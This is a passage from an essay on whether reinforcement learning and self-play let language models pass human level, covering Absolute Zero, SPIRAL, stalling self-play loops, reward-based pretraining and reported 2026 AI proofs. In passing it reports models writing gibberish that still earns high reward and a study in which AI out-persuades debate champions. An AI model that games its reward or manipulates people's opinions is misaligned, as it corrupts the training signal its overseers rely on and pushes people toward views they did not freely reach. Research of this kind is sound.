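RL has done worst where a problem needs a different kind of solution from those the model was trained on. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills, often to above 69% accuracy, and then tested them on problems that needed two of those skills together, which they usually failed to solve. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. These experiments tested transfer from easier problems, so RL directly on the harder ones might have done better.

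*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile these results. Its experiments used artificial reasoning tasks to control everything the model had seen. RL raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the RL problems were difficult but not out of reach. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that RL mostly makes a model more reliable where it already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour near the edge of what it can do.

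This would explain why researchers who use different problems get opposite answers. It also means that someone has to keep supplying problems near the edge of the model's ability as it improves, whereas in self-play Go the opponent does this automatically.

### A model that writes its own problems

Several of the researchers who had found base models ahead of RL-trained ones when given many attempts (large k) also tried to give a language model something like AlphaGo Zero's self-play opponent. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model both write and solve coding problems, with no human-written problems in its RL training.

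Each problem consists of a program, an input and the output. Suppose that the program doubles every number in a list and adds up the results, so that the input [1, 2, 3] gives 12. The model practises three kinds of task:

- In deduction, it sees the program and the input and has to predict 12.
- In abduction, it sees the program and 12 and has to find a suitable input. Any input that works counts, such as [6].
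- In induction, it sees a description and several pairs of inputs and outputs, and has to write a program that also works on hidden pairs.

As the proposer, the model writes a program and an input. Python runs the program on that input to get the correct output, and rejects code that fails, uses certain risky packages or gives a different result when run again. As the solver, the model attempts the task, and Python checks the answer. Abduction works like Yudkowsky's example of prime factors, so a model can set itself problems that it cannot easily solve.

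The solver's basic reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The proposer's depends on the share s of attempts in which the solver succeeds:

reward = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

The proposer gets a reward of 0.875 for a task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts, 0.125 for one it gets right seven times, and nothing for one it never or always gets right. This keeps the tasks near the limit of the solver's ability, though it favours harder tasks than an evenly matched opponent would provide.

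Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a base model specialised in programming. The model practised only coding tasks, but its average rose on six mathematics tests, from 23.9% to 39.1%, as well as on three coding tests, from 56.6% to 61.6%. Its overall average of 50.4% was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. Gains increased with model size, from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion.

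In mathematics alone, the self-trained model compares less well with models trained on human problems, one of which scored 45.8%. An ordinary instruction-tuned model from the same family scored 37.0%, only about two points below the self-trained model. Much of the gain may therefore come from getting the base model to use what it already knew. The tests recorded each model's most probable answer, so they cannot distinguish new abilities from old ones that have become more reliable.

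### Language models playing simple games

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) stayed closer to AlphaGo Zero. Language models played three zero-sum games against themselves: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a tiny version of poker), and a simple negotiation game. One network played both sides, wrote out its reasoning before each move, and was rewarded only for the final result.

One player may have an advantage, such as going first in tic-tac-toe, so the training program keeps a running average of the results for each side of each game and rewards the model for beating that average. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its scores on reasoning tests fell.

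The researchers then tested the models on eight sets of questions unrelated to the games, mainly in mathematics and science. For comparison, they trained copies of the same models to imitate 25,000 game records from a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

| Starting model | Before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
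| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Self-play beat imitation in every row, as it did when Silver and colleagues compared two Go networks. When the model trained against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores improved less than in self-play. In self-play, its win rate against a slightly earlier version of itself stayed between 50% and 53%, so the games remained close.

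The reasoning gains were large only for the three base models. The other two models, which had already had further training, gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. Self-play therefore probably taught the base models some things that ordinary training after pretraining also teaches, such as working through a problem and giving an answer in the required form. Before self-play, the base model won only 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, fewer than a player choosing moves at random (24.5%).

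SPIRAL is evidence that practice at games can improve a model's reasoning elsewhere, which AlphaGo Zero's practice at Go could not do. It did not aim to produce superhuman players, and it did not produce any. After training on all three games, the model won 54% of its tic-tac-toe and poker games against Gemini 2.0 Flash and 33% of its negotiations, while an ordinary instruction-tuned model won 46% of the negotiations. These games also leave little room for superhuman play. In tic-tac-toe, for example, two perfect players always draw.

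Both systems still depend on people for more than AlphaGo Zero did:

| System | Starting network | What people chose | What decides the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Random parameters | The game | Rules of Go |
| Absolute Zero | Pretrained on text and code | Three task types, the instructions and one trivial example program | Python |
| SPIRAL | Pretrained on text | Three games and the instructions | Rules of the games |

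The "zero" in Absolute Zero thus refers only to the RL stage. The base model had already learned to write programs from a large amount of human code, and it could hardly have proposed a valid task without that training. Zhao and colleagues say that the example program, which returns its input, was optional.

### Why these loops stall

AlphaGo Zero kept improving for 40 days, but self-play often stops improving language models much sooner. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that several systems peak early and then decline. Proposers drift towards trivial or impossible tasks. In Absolute Zero, for example, the proposer tended to write programs that just return their input.

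Researchers repeated the Absolute Zero experiment on a small scale and tracked the epiplexity of its data (Finzi and colleagues' measure of learnable structure). If self-play were giving the model increasingly rich problems, epiplexity should have grown each round. Instead, it fluctuated sharply for all three kinds of task. The solver's ability declined, and the problems became less varied.

Stronger proposers generally produced data with more learnable structure, and induction tasks contained much more of it than the other two kinds of task. As the solver grew, the amount of structure it extracted, measured as epiplexity, first rose and then fell, which Liu, Qi and colleagues attribute to larger models memorising the data. They call their experiments diagnostic rather than exhaustive. They also warn that epiplexity is a new measure with little validation, and that learnable structure may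 be useless for the task at hand.

They propose three remedies: update the proposer and checker as the solver improves, increase the model's size or thinking time, and let the system look for outside information. The third remedy reflects their view that a closed loop can only draw on what the model already contains. This cannot be the whole explanation, because AlphaGo Zero's loop was also closed, and its network stayed the same size throughout a run.

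The difference in opponents may matter more. In Go, an opponent gains only by finding a move that wins, so the difficulties it creates are relevant to the game. A proposer gains from any task that the solver sometimes fails, including a tedious sum with very long numbers, which can be hard without teaching anything useful. Scale may also matter. SPIRAL's training used 400 steps of 128 samples, or 51,200 samples, about a hundredth of the number of games in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run.

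*Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2026) uses epiplexity as the reward for a model that writes training text for a second model. The generator receives a higher reward when its text reduces the second model's loss on the text generated so far. Purely repetitive or random text therefore receives little reward. Training on the generator's text improved the average score on a set of language-understanding tasks.

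This reward needs no outside checker, such as Python in Absolute Zero, so it could in principle work for subjects where nobody can verify answers. But without a checker, the reward doesn't depend on whether the answers are true. A consistent set of false statements is as learnable as a true one, so the method might help a model find patterns without making its answers more accurate.

### Replacing next-token pretraining

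All these language models begin by imitating text. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, argue that this is a mistake. In their view, predicting text encourages a model to rely on superficial patterns, and later RL cannot fully undo this. They propose teaching reasoning with RL from the start and keeping factual knowledge in a separate memory that the model can access.

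Their most direct evidence comes from Go on a small 9×9 board. They trained one program with RL from scratch and others to imitate the games of the top 100 players. They then trained some of the imitators further with RL, using a penalty to keep them close to what they had learned by imitation. Developers often use a similar penalty with language models.

| Opponent of the program trained only with RL | Its win rate |
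|---|---|
| Imitation only | 100% |
| Imitation, then RL with a weak penalty | 66% |
| Imitation, then RL with a strong penalty | 92% |

The gap grew with the penalty, so the experiment is better evidence against keeping a program close to human play than against starting from it. Han and colleagues accept that both approaches could reach the same level without the penalty and with unlimited training. AlphaGo Master also started from human games and became superhuman. Han and colleagues argue that removing the penalty is usually impractical for language models, because without it they can start to write gibberish that still earns a high reward. However, Yue and colleagues and Chen and colleagues used no such penalty in the main training runs of their mathematics experiments.

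Han and colleagues asked a pretrained language model with 1.5 billion parameters which of four vectors was perpendicular to a given one. RL alone raised its accuracy on new questions from 89% to 93%. When the model was first trained to imitate answers with no working shown, and then trained with RL, its accuracy was 100% on the training questions but only 80% on new ones. It had learned to answer immediately, so it wrote no intermediate steps for RL to improve.

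This result is a fair warning about training on answers without working, but it does not test their proposal, because both versions started from the same model, which had learned by next-token prediction. It also provides little evidence about imitating worked solutions, which helped the model that copied DeepSeek-R1.

They also asked models to write simple programs in two obscure programming languages, with the rules given in the prompt. In one language, OpenAI's o1, an early model with extensive RL for reasoning, wrote correct programs for printing two-letter words 71% of the time when given one example, compared with 2% for GPT-4o. But o1 almost never wrote a working program to sort a list in that language, and it solved none of the harder tasks in the other. These are old models, and o1 also started from ordinary pretraining, so its lead supports adding RL to pretraining, not replacing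 it.

The hardest part of the proposal is getting started. With a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, a model choosing at random would write a particular ten-token sentence once in about 10^46 attempts. It would almost never earn a reward, and without rewards it could not improve. AlphaGo Zero did not have this problem, because even random games end with a winner.

Han and colleagues therefore suggest starting with artificial tasks that use a very small vocabulary. With ten possible tokens and answers three tokens long, a random model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, which is enough to begin learning. The vocabulary and the difficulty would then grow in stages until the model could move on to ordinary language. Their experiments do not test that last step, and they acknowledge that reasoning learned on artificial tasks might not transfer if real language requires skills those tasks lack.

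## Observation: what the strongest systems have done

The language models in the experiments on RL and self-play were small, and most were no better at mathematics than a good student. Much larger models now prove theorems that no mathematician had proved. Three results from October and November 2026 are the clearest evidence that a system can start with next-token pretraining and later outperform the best people at a task.

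### Three results in mathematics

In 1991 the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture, the conjecture that waves can focus extremely sharply only for a very short time, so the focusing is much milder at a typical moment than at the moment of sharpest focus. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof by its models along with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The proof covers every number of dimensions and also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a needle needs to point in every direction.

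Human progress on these problems had been slow. 杨 (2026) recounts in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that Guth, Wang and Zhang proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019, and that Wang and Zahl proved the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture in 2025. The model constructed an auxiliary differential equation that was key to the new proof. OpenAI had the proof on October 18 and the next day finished translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

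The second result concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. Given n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions that each involve three of them, the task is to decide whether any assignment meets all the conditions. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. Researchers had found faster methods, but all of them took time 2^(δn) for some fixed fraction δ. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that every method must take at least that kind of exponential time.

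The hypothesis is false. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a method in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) whose running time has an exponent that eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. The method also counts the solutions, which is a harder problem. OpenAI's models refuted the hypothesis independently within weeks of Anthropic's result, so it is unlikely that either company was just lucky.

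This case resembles the Go position in which experts always play A but B wins more often. As 杨 notes, researchers generally believed the hypothesis, and hundreds of papers assumed it. A model that only predicted what experts write would have continued most texts on the subject as if the hypothesis were true. But the consensus may also have made the problem look harder than it was, since few people search hard for a method they believe does not exist. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, similarly told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, and that some of these problems may therefore have easy solutions.

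That explanation works less well for the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had tried to prove since 1859. The hypothesis implies that the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by not much more than √x. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on November 20 that he and Claude had proved it. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers.

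A company that tries its model on thousands of open problems and publishes only the successes will also make the model seem stronger than it is. In a comment reproduced in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that people could reasonably suspect earlier results of being famous problems that happened to suit AI. But the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign.

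These proofs exceed human level in the strictest sense used in this debate, since they go beyond what anyone knew. Silver and Sutton expected imitation to have a limit partly because human writing contains no theorems that nobody has proved yet. Systems that started from human writing have now proved some such theorems. So even if imitation has a limit, starting with it does not hold a system to human level, as AlphaGo Master had already shown in Go. The proofs do not refute Silver and Sutton's narrower claim about imitation alone, because these systems relied on much more than imitation.

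### Search and human help

The amount of computing behind these results varies widely. Anthropic's model found the core of its 3-SAT method with 14 million tokens of output and "no human input", and researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. That token count may leave out earlier failed attempts. OpenAI's September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, used roughly 10,000 agents (copies of a model that work on a task by themselves) and cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

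Most results seem to need much less computing than the Navier–Stokes run. On October 6 OpenAI released 706 results. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive public service, which implies about 2,100 hours for all 706. OpenAI also published ten summaries of the model's reasoning, along with statistics on how many problems it had attempted. Outsiders need those statistics to judge how selective the list of successes is.

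Even a single agent can search by trying one approach in its written reasoning, abandoning it and starting another. Developers can also organise the search through the prompt. The prompt for another OpenAI proof included an instruction to divide the work among as many as 64 agents. Sutherland told Scientific American that most of that prompt was meant to get the model to put in enough effort.

Human help also varied. In an account that Mowshowitz quotes at length, Alpöge describes a collaboration with Claude. It started from an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov that proves a version of the Riemann hypothesis for number systems built from polynomials. The argument relies on functions that are zero to a high order at many points, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge had seen how two ideas combined in a simplified setting, and he steered the work towards a similar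 situation in the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him. Among other things, it suggested studying the primes up to X by chaining together about √X copies of a standard construction, each of which imitates one order of zero.

Alpöge's timeline of the advances that led to the proof begins with a result that OpenAI announced on October 6. The proof therefore drew on a human mathematician, Anthropic's Claude and a discovery by OpenAI's model. It is excellent evidence of what this combination can do, but weaker evidence that Claude would have found the proof by itself.

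It is also unclear whether the models discover new ideas or combine known ones very well. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, said in March 2026 that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Alpöge's account suggests a new connection, but Williams writes that the proof is still too long and rough to tell how much of it will be useful elsewhere.

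Earlier, in May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Wood said that the proof used ideas very similar to some in the literature without crediting them. This looks like what Abreu and colleagues call skill generalization, in which a model combines things that different people knew. If so, skill generalization can go much further than their experiments with invented facts suggested, since it was enough to answer a question that specialists had been unable to answer.

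### Where the same kind of system does badly

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) explains how the company estimates its coding agents' success rate at completing its research tasks without human help. In October 2026, the agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

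| Time a person would need | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, but the drop is smaller than a simple model predicts. If a six-hour task were two independent three-hour tasks, each with a 46% chance of success, agents would finish 21% of six-hour tasks. They finished 35%. Some tasks may suit the agents whatever their length, or researchers may hand over long tasks only when they expect success. The estimates don't include a success rate for people on the same tasks, so they show where agents do better or worse but can't show where people outperform them.

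*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) directly compared models with humans at judging research. Models were given 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human. Random guessing on 92 pairs would reach 60% about one time in 25, so even the best model's score is weak evidence of any skill. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026 with three newer models, two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

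*TASTE* can show that a model's judgement is worse than that of experts, but not that it is better, because its labels record which proposal experts preferred. Nobody carried out both projects to compare what could be learned from them. A model with better judgement than the experts would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them, just as the human-trained Go network would be penalised for preferring the stronger move B. This limitation hardly changes the verdict on current models, because their scores are near chance.

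In practice, people also make this kind of decision. In an earlier report with the same main title (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

### Does ability follow checkable rewards?

If RL is what takes models past human level, they should be furthest ahead of humans on tasks where a machine can check success. Yudkowsky concluded from the Riemann proof that the methods should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

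| Task | Result | What can decide success |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | Solved problems that no person had solved | A proof checker |
| Writing code to run models for users | 25% of tasks completed unaided | Tests and measured speed |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% of tasks completed unaided | Often a judgement, or what happens later |
| Predicting neuroscience results | 81% right, against 63% for experts | The published result |
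| Persuading people | Ahead of champion debaters | Changes in opinion, or money given |
| Judging safety proposals | 60% agreement, against 77% for humans | Expert opinion |

The first and last rows fit the prediction very well, but the rows between them do not. Code that runs models should be among the easier things to check, because developers can test its outputs and measure its speed. Yet agents did much worse at writing it than at monitoring, where success often means recognising that something looks wrong. The coding tasks may be harder, or involve private code unlike anything in the training data. A check makes it possible to train on results, but this helps only if the task is within the model's ability and developers build training tasks around the check, which is expensive when each attempt needs a large cluster of processors.

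The neuroscience row is a clearer counterexample, because the base models that Luo and colleagues tested on BrainBench beat experts without ever being rewarded for correct predictions.

Persuasion is the most interesting case because no program can check whether an argument is convincing. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

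There are at least two explanations, involving different stages of training. One is that a model can immediately produce relevant facts about almost any subject, while a debater knows only a few subjects well. The model learned each of those facts from some human source during pretraining. In this respect it resembles Abreu and colleagues' network, which pooled the knowledge of many specialists.

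The other explanation is that persuasion can provide a reward for training, because researchers can measure it by asking people for their opinion before and after a conversation or by counting the money they give. In Silver and Sutton's terms this is a grounded reward, even though it comes from people. In an earlier study, from 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues used such measurements to train a model to predict which replies would change people's minds. Using this model to choose among candidate replies made the chatbots more persuasive. They also found that chatbots persuaded people more when they made more factual claims in a conversation, which fits the explanation from breadth. Ordinary chat training may also make chatbots more persuasive, because it rewards answers that human raters find convincing.

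An AI's win over a debate champion is therefore a counterexample to the view that AI exceeds people only where software can verify the answer. It is a weaker counterexample to the view that exceeding people requires feedback from results, because anyone can collect such feedback on persuasion by checking whether people were persuaded.

Mathematics does not fit the simple version of the prediction neatly. OpenAI's models had a proof of local smoothing a day before they had a Lean version of it. The search therefore apparently did not depend on a proof checker approving each step, and the models had to judge which lines of argument were promising. RL on problems with checkable answers may have taught them that judgement, which would mean that the benefit of such training extends beyond what the checker can verify. *TASTE* suggests that the benefit does not yet extend to judging research proposals.

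### Why a finished system cannot settle the cause

At least four things could explain how a model produced a new proof: what it learned in pretraining, what it learned in RL, how much it searched when it was given the problem, and what help it had from tools and people. Different combinations of these can produce the same proof.

Suppose a base model would find a certain proof once in a million attempts. With three million attempts and a reliable checker, it has a 95% chance of finding the proof at least once. If RL raises the success rate to one in 300, the trained model has the same chance after only 900 attempts, which reduces the search by more than 99.9%. Someone who sees only the finished proof cannot tell whether it came from a very long search with the base model or a much shorter one after RL.

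The number of attempts would help to distinguish them, but the totals that companies publish are not enough. The model that found the 3-SAT method used 14 million tokens, too few for three million separate long attempts, so it must have been quite likely to take productive steps. That total doesn't show whether the tendency came from pretraining or RL. Finding out would require giving the base model the same problem and the same number of tokens.

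The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture in May was a general-purpose reasoning model, and OpenAI says it had neither special training for mathematics nor a framework for searching through proof strategies. This is evidence that the result did not depend on a specialised system like AlphaProof. RL could still explain it, because general training for reasoning can include many mathematics problems.

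OpenAI and Anthropic describe the systems behind the autumn results mainly as internal models. Outsiders do not know how much computing went to each training stage, which tasks the companies used for RL, or how much of the pretraining text came from earlier models already trained with RL. Training on such text blurs the distinction between pretraining and RL, because a base model that imitates an RL-trained model's worked solutions gains some of the benefits of RL through next-token prediction.

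Progress over time is just as hard to interpret. Ord predicts that imitation slows down near the top of the human range while RL passes straight through it. His prediction is about the learning curve of one method, whereas the rise in OpenAI's success rates between March and October 2026 reflects new models, new tools and researchers' growing experience of which tasks to delegate.

A laboratory could separate the effects of RL, search and tools by testing a base model and its RL-trained successor on the same unsolved problems, each with several search budgets and with and without tools. Researchers have made such comparisons with models of about 7 billion parameters, but they still dispute whether RL adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. Nobody outside the companies can repeat these comparisons with the models that produced the new theorems.

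### A company that leaves out human data

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, has founded Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to reach superintelligence through RL without pretraining on human data. The company raised roughly a billion dollars in 2026. Its plan follows from the argument of *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, but is more radical than that essay's main example from mathematics, AlphaProof, which began with human proofs.

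The company has to get training started without human examples, a problem Han and colleagues also faced when they proposed replacing next-token pretraining. Its developers need environments that reward very simple behaviour first and then become harder, while always leaving the system more to learn. AlphaStar played very badly when it trained without human games, which suggests that starting this way can be hard.

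Success would show that a system can outperform people across many subjects without learning from human text, which would extend AlphaGo Zero's result far beyond board games. It would not show that human text limits systems to human level, since systems that started from it have already outperformed the best mathematicians on some problems. A fair comparison of the two approaches would also require similar amounts of computing and the same tests, as in Silver and colleagues' experiment with two Go networks.

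Failure would be harder to interpret. Pretraining gives a model a lot of information for the computing it uses. A company that gave up this head start might fall short because it ran out of money or lacked good enough simulated worlds, even if its method had no ceiling.
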